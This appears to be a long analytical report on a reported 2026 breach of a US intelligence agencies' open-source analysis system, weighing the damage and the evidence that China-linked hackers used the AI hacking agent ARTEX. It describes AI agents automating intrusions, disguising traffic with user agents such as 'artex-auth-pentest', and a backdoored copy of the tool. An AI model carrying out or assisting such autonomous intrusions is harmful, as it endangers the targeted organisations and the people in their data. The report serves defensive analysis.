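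No scan can reliably tell these users apart. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the exposed copies found by early November were in use alongside other malicious tools. That is at least 140 copies out of a little over 1,400. The presence of those other tools is uncertain evidence of crime, because professional testers also keep attack tools on their machines.

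The scans also miss installations behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI thinks the true total is probably much higher. A careful intelligence service would be among the users most likely to hide its console. The counts are good evidence that ARTEX is easy to get and that many people have tried it, but they do not measure the number of attackers and cannot help identify who broke into the analysis system.

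### The eleven days before the disclosure

The FBI issued its alert eleven days before the New York Times disclosed the breach of the analysis system. The timing alone does not show that the intelligence agencies ignored a warning, because the hackers may have entered before 13 November or by a route that the FBI's advice would not have closed. Neither the date nor the route is public.

Fox News's sources placed the breach in the week of 16 November, between three and nine days after the alert. If the hackers first got in that week, the agencies had little time to act on the alert. They could have restricted an exposed administration page in an afternoon, but finding and repairing every neglected system can take months. If the sources meant the week when someone noticed the breach, the hackers may already have been inside when the FBI published its advice.

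In that case, the alert may even have helped, because staff who searched their records for the indicators of compromise it contained might have found an intrusion they would otherwise have missed. No source has said this happened, but a discovery soon after the alert is as consistent with staff heeding it as with staff ignoring it.

Information about ARTEX was also public before the alert. CrowdStrike's findings on South Korea were public by 8 October. On 21 October Microsoft listed government among the sectors that Storm-0940 had targeted, and Censys published its count on 5 November. Anyone arguing that the agencies responded slowly would have to start with the five weeks before the alert and with whatever US officials knew privately. They would also need firmer evidence that the hackers used ARTEX, since that claim so far rests on unnamed sources.

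## How serious the exposure was

The people who told reporters about the breach mostly described it as minor, saying that the system was unclassified, the exposure was limited and the problem had already been dealt with. But Ben Bernstein of Huntress told CyberScoop that unclassified does not mean harmless. Both views could be right, because nobody has said publicly what the hackers copied, if anything. Official documents describe what US agencies buy and how they search it, which gives some idea of what the hackers could have found.

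### The case for reassurance

No source has said that the hackers reached a classified network, where the names of the CIA's foreign agents and the text of intercepted messages belong. Losing that information could get people killed. The December reporting does not contradict this, because the "sensitive networks" at the CIA and FBI that AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) mentions could well be unclassified.

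Much of the raw material is also on sale. A panel of outside advisers wrote in a 2022 report for ODNI, declassified in June 2023, that a large and growing amount of commercial data is available to the public, including foreign intelligence services. The panel cited Duke University researchers who found that three of ten major data brokers advertised data that could identify US military personnel. The researchers warned that a foreign service could buy such data through a front company.

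In May 2026 three members of Congress complained that the Justice Department had left CIA facilities off its list of places whose location data cannot be sold to rival countries, according to *Wyden, Heinrich, Jacobs* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. If they are right, a rival may be able to buy phone location data from around the CIA's headquarters. Hackers who copied a commercial dataset from the analysis system may therefore have gained little more than the money it would have cost to buy.

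Some of the agencies' interests are easy to guess even without the breach. *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reproduces commercial satellite images bought by a US intelligence agency that show Chinese aircraft carriers. China would already expect the United States to watch its carriers.

The most sensitive work is probably done on other systems. The ODNI panel wrote that agencies use purchased data to plan clandestine operations and develop cover identities, but that they restrict access to this work and keep it out of ordinary intelligence reporting. It is unlikely to be on a system that three agencies share. Analysts with a sensitive question could also have the data copied to a classified network and search it there.

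The claim that the exposure was limited is harder to assess because CyberScoop's source gave no measure. "Limited" could refer to the number of records, the number of users or how long the hackers had access, and even brief access can be damaging if hackers copy a sensitive file.

### What OSINT systems hold

US agencies call purchased material "commercially available information". The ODNI panel found examples in public contracts that agencies had signed or considered. The Coast Guard wanted software to collect, translate and analyse open sources. The Navy wanted a database of people and facilities connected with targets of US sanctions. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) received location data from smartphones around the world and separated out the data from American phones. It told Congress in January 2021 that it had allowed searches of the American data five times in two and a half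 years.

Brokers often remove names from such data, but this offers little protection. The panel cited a 2019 New York Times investigation in which reporters obtained more than 50 billion location records from the phones of over 12 million people. Using public information, the reporters started identifying the phones' owners within minutes. They tracked President Trump's movements through the phone of a Secret Service agent.

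Some of the data agencies buy isn't on sale to everyone. The official definition on the intelligence community's web page *Commercially Available Information* includes data that companies supply only to governments. If the analysis system held such data, the hackers may have reached material they could not have bought.

In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies were using Osiris, an AI tool that the CIA had developed. Osiris summarised public and commercial material and let analysts ask further questions through a chatbot. No source has connected Osiris with the breach, but its design suggests that an OSINT system may accumulate a record of the questions analysts typed as well as data.

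The agencies have also been trying to share more of what they buy. The open-source strategy that ODNI and the CIA published in March 2024 runs through 2026 and aims partly to coordinate purchases and widen access to the data. The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details* describes the document as six pages long, with few details. The Intercept (2025) reported on ODNI's plan for a shared portal for commercial data. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, called the project a "one-stop shop" that would sidestep Americans' privacy protections. ODNI spokesperson Olivia Coleman replied that ODNI was cutting duplicate contracts and making sure it upheld Americans' rights.

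No source links the portal with the analysis system. But sharing creates a security risk as well as any privacy risk, because a single break-in to a system used by several agencies can expose the interests of all of them, as may have happened here.

ODNI published its first report on these purchases in September 2026. It includes statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and figures for some of their spending (Sherman, 2026, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*). These totals don't show which datasets were on the analysis system.

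### What searches can give away

Bernstein was more concerned about what analysts do with the data than about the data itself. He told CyberScoop that someone who can see their searches and the topics they follow gets "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots" without opening a classified file. He commented by email as an outsider and did not claim to know what was on the system. His employer sells security services.

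ODNI had already recognised much the same risk. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires agencies that use a data vendor's system to consider whether the vendor could see or reuse their query terms. It is surely riskier for a hostile intelligence service to see those searches than for an American company to see them.

The framework's privacy safeguards could make the records even more revealing. Agencies can choose to audit searches, or require a written justification and a senior official's approval before an analyst searches for a known American. These measures produce files that show who searched for whom and why. If an agency stored those files on the analysis system, the hackers may have been able to read them.

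Moving sensitive work to a classified network only partly solves the problem, because the work may start with searches outside that network, which may not be well protected. Intelligence analysts at the Department of Homeland Security told the ODNI panel that they got leads from commercial business databases and then pursued them in classified databases.

An invented example shows how harmless records can become revealing. Suppose hackers copy a month of search records in which numbers replace the analysts' names. Analyst 4471 did four things:

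- On 3 March, the analyst ordered a commercial satellite image of a foreign shipyard.
- On 5 March, the analyst looked up the owners of a small company that makes pumps.
- On 6 March, the analyst downloaded several papers by an engineer who works there.
- On 9 March, the analyst checked the programme of a conference abroad where the engineer was due to speak.

Anyone could buy the image, look up the company or read the papers, and the hackers learn very little from any single record. They first group the records by number, which shows that one person was interested in all four subjects. They then sort the records by date, which suggests that the analyst went from the shipyard to the company and then to the engineer.

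Next, the hackers' government compares the records with its own secrets. Suppose the shipyard is building a new submarine and secretly chose the pump company as a supplier on 1 March. The government now has reason to suspect that the United States learned of the choice within four days. It can look for a leak among the few people who knew and watch the engineer at the conference to see if an American approaches.

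The records are revealing mainly because the other government could compare them with secret information. A journalist with the same four records would learn only that somebody was interested in a shipyard and some pumps. The agency that lost the records would struggle to judge the damage, because it would have to know what the other government could compare them with.

The other government could also suspect a leak where there was none. The analyst may have read about the pump company in a trade magazine. But a counter-intelligence service has the resources to check false leads, and an innocent engineer could suffer as a result.

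Bernstein's point about blind spots is much less convincing than his point about priorities. Frequent searches are good evidence that a subject interested analysts, but if they never searched for a particular missile programme on the analysis system, they may have overlooked it or studied it only on classified networks. The hackers could not easily tell which.

Search records can also show which sources analysts trust. A government that knew which local news site or ship-tracking service the CIA relied on could plant false information there. The false information would be hard to notice and would do more lasting damage than losing any one dataset.

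### The theft of personnel files in 2015

The loss of unclassified data has badly hurt the US government before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, discovered that hackers had copied information from background checks on 21.5 million people. The files included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. US officials suspected China.

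The CIA had reason to worry even though it kept its own officers' files elsewhere. A rival could compare OPM's background check files on State Department staff with a list of the people working at a US embassy, and anyone without a file might be a CIA officer. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

The OPM files were probably far worse to lose than most of what an OSINT system holds. Applicants had supplied the details in confidence, data brokers did not sell them, and people cannot change their fingerprints. Search records usually become less useful as an agency's priorities change, although one that pointed to a human source could stay dangerous for years. OPM also established what data it had lost, whereas no source has said that the hackers copied anything from the analysis system.

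The OPM case is also a reason to be cautious about early assurances. OPM learned of an intrusion in March 2014 and believed it had expelled the hackers in May. According to a 2016 report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, another intruder had already entered with a contractor's credentials and copied the background files that summer. OPM did not discover this until the following April. Its first public estimate, in June 2015, was that the theft affected about four million people. The much larger figure came a month later, after investigators examined a second set of records.

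Hackers in the 2014 intrusion also took manuals and other documents about OPM's computer systems. An OPM official later called some of these outdated, but the committee's staff thought the documents would have helped an intruder find the background files. The sources who called the 2026 breach resolved may well be right, but they spoke soon after its discovery, and OPM's managers had been confident at a similar stage.

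### The facts that would settle the question

The search logs matter most. A few days of searches would show the hackers some of what analysts were working on, while several years would show how US interests had changed and which events had prompted a response. If the logs didn't contain names and justifications, the hackers would have to guess which searches belonged together and what the analysts wanted to know.

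A list of user accounts could be almost as valuable. The hackers could use names and work email addresses to choose people to approach or send malicious messages to, and passwords could work on other systems if users had repeated them. The list could be more useful to hackers working for an intelligence service that already had the OPM files than to ordinary criminals, because the service could look up the relatives and debts of analysts who had applied for clearances before 2015.

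If the hackers took purchased data, the people it describes could suffer more than the agencies. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data that does not seem very sensitive on its own can raise serious privacy concerns when combined. The agencies may already have cleaned the data and matched records about the same person, which would make it easier for the hackers to use. The European think tank interface has warned that reliance on large commercial datasets may expose intelligence agencies and their staff to hostile actors. Even a list of the datasets would show what the agencies thought worth buying.

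Analysts' notes would save the hackers much of the guesswork in the pump example, because they can contain the analyst's conclusions and remaining uncertainties. Staff should not put classified facts on an unclassified system. But the New York Times pointed out that spy agencies use open-source data alongside other intelligence, so an analyst could hint at a secret by recording why a public document seemed important.

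Investigators would also need to know whether the hackers changed anything. No source has suggested that they did. If they had, analysts might keep using false records long after the hackers had left, and the agencies would need clean copies to compare them against.

Finally, the damage depends on whether the hackers could use the system to reach others. It may have held credentials for data vendors' services or shared a login system with other unclassified networks. Agencies may also have moved files from it to classified networks through controlled gateways, which should detect malicious code but could miss some. CyberScoop's source said no other systems were "currently at risk", which does not rule out an earlier risk. The hackers may also have changed the credentials of other applications, as the agents did in the ConnectWise attack. The agencies would have to check for such changes and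 replace every credential the analysis system held before they could be confident that the hackers could not get back in.

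## The case that China-linked hackers were responsible

Analysts' search records would be far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than to a criminal, so the damage depends partly on who broke in. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, changed quickly. On 24 November the New York Times cited only two people who saw early signs of Chinese involvement. Ten days later, officials were quite confident that the hackers had links to China.

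The officials spoke anonymously, and no agency had publicly confirmed their view by the evening of 4 December, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026).

### What officials said on 4 December

Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush wrote the second article, which covered three break-ins. Officials were quite confident only about who broke into the analysis system. Constantin reports that "some officials and experts" thought China-linked hackers using ARTEX had likely also broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Some of those experts may work outside the government.

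Other news outlets often dropped this distinction. IANS wrote that hackers linked to China "most likely" broke into all three systems, and the Reuters story on AsiaOne called the hackers "suspected" throughout.

"Quite confident" is also not a formal rating. In written assessments, US intelligence agencies usually rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the information behind a judgement. The officials may have been summarising such an assessment or giving a personal impression. The phrase may also be the reporters' own, since Inquisitr relays it without quotation marks.

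The officials became more confident as they investigated the breaches, according to the New York Post's summary of the article, which Inquisitr cites. This is plausible because investigators need days to copy the affected machines, reconstruct the intruder's commands and compare the traces with earlier cases, and ARTEX tends to leave many traces.

One public document appeared in the meantime, a 30 November alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks. CISA wrote that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools, including at federal civilian agencies. The alert is good evidence that hackers have used such tools against the US government. However, CISA named no victims or country, and the alert may not cover the analysis system, because the CIA and the Pentagon are responsible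 for their own networks.

According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026), officials told the New York Times that the hackers' use of ARTEX, their choice of targets and other forensic details had pointed them to China. YAC News is not reliable on every detail, since it also writes that ODNI confirmed the intrusion, which goes further than the sentence ODNI's official gave the press in November.

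### What the use of ARTEX contributes

The New York Post called the use of ARTEX in all three attacks a major sign that China was involved. A Chinese engineer wrote the tool, and at least three groups that researchers link to China have used it. Storm-0940 attacked ConnectWise's customers, and Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations. Microsoft named the third, Salt Typhoon, on 25 November. Two years ago, the US government blamed Salt Typhoon for a long compromise of telecommunications networks that threatened the FBI's wiretap systems.

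The engineer's nationality is weak evidence, because anyone could download the code. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted more than 12,000 forks by 8 October. That looks high next to the FBI's estimate of at most 2,000 stars, since GitHub projects usually have more stars than forks. But even a tenth as many forks would be far too many to point to a suspect.

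The tool's early publicity is slightly better evidence. According to Wiz, the Chinese technology company Baidu ran a contest for automated attack tools in September, and ARTEX won. Chinese hackers were therefore probably among the first to hear of the tool.

Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the New York Times that when a new tool offers a better way to hack, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it".

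Recent cases support him. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against about 30 organisations in 2025 and broke into several. Vapor Panda was using ARTEX by 17 October, less than three months after its release, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

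But Cary's argument would be stronger if the break-in had happened in August, when few people had tried ARTEX. By late November, web crawlers had recorded thousands of new consoles, and North Korean and criminal groups were also using the tool, so early adopters were hard to pick out. Criminals had also adopted it quickly, as shown by the attacks on South Korean banks that came to light in September.

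Cary's description of what Chinese hackers do when a new tool appears also leaves a logical gap. Investigators have to work back from the tool to its user, and that depends on how many other people use it.

### Other forensic details

Officials have not said publicly what the "other forensic details" are. In similar cases, investigators compare an intruder's network addresses, files and habits with those from earlier break-ins. Wiz did this in October, when it examined attacks on several software companies and concluded that they overlapped with Storm-0940's activity. It cited shared infrastructure (the servers and addresses attackers work from), tools and patterns of attack.

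An attacker's tools and patterns of behavior are weaker evidence of who they are when the tool is ARTEX. Wiz found that the agent behaved consistently across the companies it attacked. Within minutes of first contact, it downloaded the code and technical documentation that each website exposed. Another group using the same software might well follow the same sequence, because the agents choose most of the steps. Infrastructure is more promising evidence, since each group has to find its own servers.

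AI is also making custom malware less useful for identifying attackers. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same code in each, so a group that can easily write new code is harder to track. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a group it calls SilkParasite, which uses AI to expand its collection of malware. The group had created seven families of tools for controlling other people's computers remotely, five of which researchers had not previously documented. Bitdefender had only medium confidence that SilkParasite was linked to China.

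### SpyCloud's rented server

The most specific evidence reporters have described comes from SpyCloud, a Texas security company. SpyCloud gave the New York Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to rent, Constantin reports. Activity on the server matched the working day in China, according to YAC News.

Hackers rent servers to hide where their attacks come from, but those servers can hold records of logins, commands and stolen files, which a careless operator may leave exposed. In October, CrowdStrike recovered some agent transcripts from one of Vapor Panda's ARTEX controllers, which had intermittently exposed them along with the group's tools and target files. Such transcripts can show what an operator asked for and what the agents did in response, which is very hard to reconstruct from the victim's side.

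An office day from nine to six in Beijing runs from eight in the evening to five in the morning in Washington in late November, so a hacker who keeps those hours is probably not working a normal day in the United States. But working hours only narrow the search to a band of longitude. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines share China's time zone. North Korea is one hour ahead, and Cambodia, where one of the criminal gangs that use ARTEX is based, is one hour behind. People start work at different times, so a one-hour difference is easy to miss.

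Palo Alto Networks, another security company, used evidence of this kind to conclude only that a group it had studied was based in Asia. According to longform.social, the group had surveyed government infrastructure associated with 155 countries. Its working hours fitted China's time zone, and its language settings, preference for regional tools and choice of targets pointed to the same part of the world.

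ARTEX makes working hours harder to interpret as a clue because its agents can run around the clock. Investigators would learn much more from a daytime pattern in human actions, such as logging in, setting a goal or redirecting an agent, than from one in the server's total traffic. Hackers can also fake their hours, and automation makes this easier because an operator in another country could start the agents at nine in the morning, Beijing time.

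The server also matters to this case only if something links it to the analysis system, such as its address appearing in the system's records. Without that link, it could still show that someone in China's time zone was attacking American organisations, but few people would dispute that.

### How weak clues add up

Officials could reasonably be quite confident that China-linked hackers were responsible even if no single clue were strong. In an example with invented numbers, China-linked hackers carried out half of 200 break-ins at government agencies, and other hackers carried out the rest.

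Suppose the hackers used ARTEX in 60 of the China-linked cases and 30 of the others. The chance that a case involving ARTEX is linked to China is then 60 in 90, or about 67%. Now suppose the hackers worked during Chinese business hours in 80% of those 60 cases and 20% of the other 30. Both clues then appear in 48 China-linked cases and 6 others, which raises the chance of a China link to 48 in 54, or about 89%, when both are present.

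This calculation treats the clues as independent, which they may not be, because several of the other known ARTEX users live in or near China's time zone. If half of the 30 other ARTEX cases fitted Chinese working hours, there would be 48 China-linked cases and 15 others, and the chance that China-linked hackers were responsible would be about 76%. The two clues together would still help, but much less than they seemed to.

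If officials initially thought China was a likely culprit because the victim was an intelligence system, they cannot fairly count the choice of target again as evidence.

### The choice of targets

The victim fits China's record. Free Press Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected Of Using AI-Powered Artex Tool To Breach FBI, CIA* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Chinese intelligence services have put considerable resources over the past 15 years into breaking into sensitive US government networks for national security secrets and foreign policy information. A criminal would have had less reason to choose the analysis system, because much of the data in such systems is already on sale.

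The Agriculture Department is a less obvious target for spies. Cary's second point, that China's security services have a long list of targets including well-defended government agencies, could explain why they would attack it. A tool like ARTEX would be especially useful to a service with a long list, because its agents can work on many targets at once. But if almost every federal agency is a plausible Chinese target, the choice of the Agriculture Department is very weak evidence of who attacked it.

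The targets of the Vapor Panda campaign were more revealing, because few criminals would want all of them. CrowdStrike's list included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, and American defence companies and think tanks. In one operation the group went after 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely intrusion at that of a third, and the compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny cautions that no government or victim had confirmed the findings.

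*Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations, less than 5% of those the group targeted. This is why a list of targets is better evidence of a hacker's aims than a list of victims. The hacker chooses the targets but not whose defences fail. The public knows of only three systems that the November hackers may have broken into, and those three might have been the weakest of several hundred targets.

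Officials and specialists also told the New York Times that so many simultaneous intrusions were unusual for Chinese hackers. By itself, this is slight evidence against Chinese responsibility. The officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several break-ins in quick succession. That is plausible, but AI could have helped any other hackers do the same.

### How the Chinese state uses contractors

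According to YAC News, officials called the hackers China-affiliated but did not say whom they worked for. The hackers could be staff of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, or of the People's Liberation Army. They could also work for one of the private companies that both institutions hire.

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department accused one such company, the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company, of running hacking platforms for the ministry and the military since at least 2018. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) mentions two platforms. The hackers disguised their activity as ordinary network traffic and sold what they stole to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). The department seized three internet domains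 connected with the company, KEYT reported.

The platforms are useful to the state because the customer does not have to build or hide anything. Rouse, a researcher who has long studied how suspected Chinese hackers disguise their traffic, told CNN he had never seen such a "fully self-contained ecosystem" (CTV News, *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*).

This arrangement complicates attribution. If several customers share a platform, investigators may be able to trace its network addresses to the company without learning which customer ordered a particular break-in. Rouse pointed out that a business with paying customers has a paper trail, and those payments might identify the customer.

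Other contractors act on direct orders. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that the Shanghai State Security Bureau had told employees of technology companies to hack American universities and businesses, according to Axios' *Beijing's hackers are playing the long game* (2025). Axios also reports that files leaked from the contractor I-Soon in early 2024 showed its hackers targeting US government agencies and major newspapers.

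According to a story in the Daily Herald, an FBI official told reporters that some contractors find an unknown software flaw, scan for vulnerable systems, break in and only then look for someone to buy the access. The official said this creates hundreds of victims instead of a few and makes it hard to tell which of them China wanted.

A contractor like that could explain the odd mix of victims in November. It might have pointed ARTEX at the whole federal government, broken into any system with an unpatched flaw, and hoped that the Ministry of State Security would pay for some of what it obtained. No source has reported this. If it happened, the hackers would be China-linked, but their choice of targets would not be evidence of what Beijing had ordered.

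### The correction in the Nanjing case

The Justice Department corrected its August announcement within days. Early reports, including those from CNA and Semafor, said the hackers had broken into the Federal Reserve and the Senate. According to YAC News, the department then clarified that the company's tools had targeted both institutions but had not breached them.

The FBI affidavit supporting the domain seizures had been more carefully worded. CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* reports that the affidavit listed the National Institutes of Health and three Energy Department laboratories among the "victims", a word that indicated successful break-ins. It listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Justice Department as "targeted".

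The department was wrong about which institutions the hackers had entered, and the correction did not withdraw the accusation against the company. Still, the mistake appeared in a formal announcement, even though there was an accurate affidavit to check it against. The officials who spoke about the November break-ins had given the public neither a formal announcement nor an affidavit.

US agencies sometimes publish a much fuller case. On 8 October 2026, the FBI, CISA, NSA and partners in six other countries issued *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, a 58-page advisory. It named a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, that had "enabled" the hackers, explained their methods and included indicators of compromise that anyone could download. Most of that information concerns the attackers, so the agencies could publish something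 similar about the November break-in without revealing what the analysis system held.

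## The case that the attribution is unproven

No US agency has publicly accused China, or anyone else, of breaking into the analysis system. The officials who were quite confident about it spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their evidence.

The FBI's publications do not supply the missing evidence. Pavithran points out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's 13 November alert did not connect ARTEX with the breaches at federal agencies or blame China for them. If the breaches came the following week, as Fox News's sources said, the alert could hardly have done so. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) came out on 5 December, a day after the New York Times reported the officials' view. It lists about a hundred network addresses linked to recent AI-enabled attacks, but its technical details do not tie any of them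 to a particular victim or country.

The public can see only one of the officials' reasons for suspecting China, the choice of targets. The "other forensic details" they mentioned could range from a server that Chinese hackers had used before to a vague similarity in style.

### Who else uses ARTEX

In its report of 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had used ARTEX. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state-backed groups, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two are Storm-0940, which attacked ConnectWise's customers, and Storm-3358.

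YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) counts Storm-3358 and Storm-0940 as criminal gangs, but Microsoft's own pages support this only for Storm-3358. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) calls Storm-3358 "financially motivated" and says it began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Microsoft considers Storm-0940 aligned with the Chinese state, and the title of Microsoft's October report calls the group's campaign "nation-state". The mistake probably comes from the name "Storm", which Microsoft gives to groups it is still studying, whatever their motive.

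The corrected count is three Chinese groups, two North Korean and one criminal. This supports the officials' case slightly more than YAC News's version does, but it does not mean that half of all ARTEX attacks are Chinese, because Microsoft listed the groups it had recognised and did not count their break-ins. One gang could have carried out more attacks than the three Chinese groups together, and many of the tool's users have not been named.

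North Korea is the most plausible alternative among the states on the list. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged a member of the North Korean group that Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet, saying its hackers had extorted money from American hospitals and used it to pay for break-ins at defence companies, NASA and two US Air Force bases. The group thus has a record of spying on the US government. It also seems to use AI heavily. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 files that Onyx Sleet had created in August and September 2026 to trick particular targets, dozens of them within minutes of one another.

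No source has reported evidence that North Korea broke into the analysis system. But the reasons officials have published for the attribution would also fit the North Korean group Onyx Sleet fairly well, since it uses ARTEX, works in a time zone close to China's and wants American secrets. If investigators have ruled it out, they must have used evidence they have not published.

### How little the tool proves alone

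The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator starts by assuming that China-linked hackers and everyone else are equally likely to be responsible, and that ARTEX is twice as likely to turn up in a break-in by China-linked hackers as in one by others. Finding ARTEX doubles the odds to 2 to 1, which raises the chance that the hackers were China-linked from 50% to 67% and leaves a one-in-three chance that they were not.

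The investigator might then find a second clue that is three times as likely if China was responsible as if it was not. If this clue is independent of the first, they can multiply by three again, bringing the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

However, clues about an ARTEX attack are often related. If the second clue is a familiar sequence of steps, the tool's agents may have chosen it. The investigator has already counted the use of ARTEX as evidence, and should count the sequence only for what it indicates about the person directing the tool.

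| Evidence | Odds of a China link | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| ARTEX | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| ARTEX and an independent clue, three times as likely | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| ARTEX and a related clue, only 1.5 times as likely among ARTEX users | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| ARTEX and a clue that any user of the tool would leave | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The difference between 75% and 86% matters to intelligence analysts because Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard US agencies follow in written assessments, defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. An analyst who treated related clues as independent could choose the wrong term even after judging each clue correctly.

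The starting point matters too. A sceptic who began with a one-in-four chance of Chinese responsibility would reach only 67% with both independent clues.

The officials' best answer is that they may have much stronger evidence. If investigators had found a server match that was 50 times as likely with China responsible as without, that clue alone would raise a 50% probability of Chinese responsibility to 98%, and the sceptic's estimate to 94%. The unpublished forensic details therefore matter far more than the tool.

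### How traces can mislead

Attackers can change many of the traces that investigators use. When a program contacts a website, it usually identifies itself with a short text called a user agent. The FBI gives "artex-auth-pentest" as an example from ARTEX attacks and warns that attackers may alter or fake this text. Some user agents include words such as "authorized" or "security-scan", presumably to make defenders mistake the attack for a permitted test. A hacker using a different tool could insert "artex" in the same way.

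Greig reports that Microsoft told defenders to rely on behaviour rather than user agents and network addresses, which attackers "can and do vary". The most durable sign of ARTEX is a burst of varied requests, with failed attempts quickly retried in a different form. An attacker cannot easily hide this pattern without slowing down, but other AI hacking frameworks can produce it too.

Rented servers cause similar problems because providers reassign their addresses. An address that links the analysis system to an earlier Chinese campaign would be good evidence only if the dates also matched.

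The person who rents a server may not be the one controlling it. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of the tool carried a backdoor, a hidden way in. Whoever planted it might be able to use the installations of people who downloaded that copy. States have done something similar. British and US agencies reported in 2019 that the Russian group Turla had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to reach further victims.

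### The attack on the 2018 Olympics

The best-known case of planted clues is the attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony, malicious software later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' network. The official website went down, the stadium's Wi-Fi failed and some spectators could not print their tickets.

Security companies that examined the code reached conflicting conclusions. Some saw similarities with the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while others found fragments they associated with Chinese hackers. The most persuasive clue was an exact match between the Rich header in one Olympic Destroyer file and a Rich header from Lazarus's software. A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a finished program, and it records the versions of the tools used to build it.

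In March 2018 the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that the header was a forgery. The header listed much older programming tools than those used to build the rest of the file. Someone had copied it from the North Korean program, apparently for investigators to find. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this attack and several others.

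The case is a good reason to distrust clues that hackers can copy, and ARTEX is easier to copy than a Rich header. A hacker who wanted to frame China could download the tool and keep Chinese working hours, which would leave the pattern that SpyCloud found. Even a hacker who didn't intend to deceive anyone could lead people to suspect China by using ARTEX, because they already associate the tool with China.

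But the case also favours the officials. On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the ceremony, anonymous US officials told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. They were right when the public evidence was still confusing, and they presumably had intelligence that the security companies lacked.

Officials have also been wrong about who was behind an attack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Defense Department computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

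False flags on the scale of Olympic Destroyer seem to be rare, and most hackers gain more from hiding than from imitating somebody else. A convincing imitation also has to be consistent across code, servers, working hours and targets. It is therefore more likely that the investigators mistook one ARTEX user for another than that somebody deliberately framed China.

### An unusual run of successes

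A sceptic could point out that officials and researchers called so many successful break-ins at once unusual for Chinese operators. ARTEX is also an odd choice for a spy because, Microsoft found, it does not try to hide its activity by default. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, a US company that develops offensive hacking technology, as saying that users of such tools gain speed but are "trading off on stealth". An intelligence service that hoped to read American analysts' searches for years would have good reason to avoid detection.

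The known Chinese cases weaken this argument. Storm-0940's password spraying was certain to attract attention. Kapko reports that Microsoft's Igor Tsyganskiy called the ConnectWise attack "one of many" in a wave of AI-driven attacks since early October. Officials who judged the November breach by what Chinese hackers did in earlier years may have been using an outdated standard.

Another, simpler explanation for the run of successes is that different hackers carried out the three break-ins, in which case China would not have had an unusual month. This is possible even if the officials were right about the analysis system, because they were less certain about the FBI and Agriculture Department cases.

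### China's reply

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the New York Times that his government opposed "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". YAC News adds that he called for international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Pavithran reports that he also spoke of "politically motivated disinformation".

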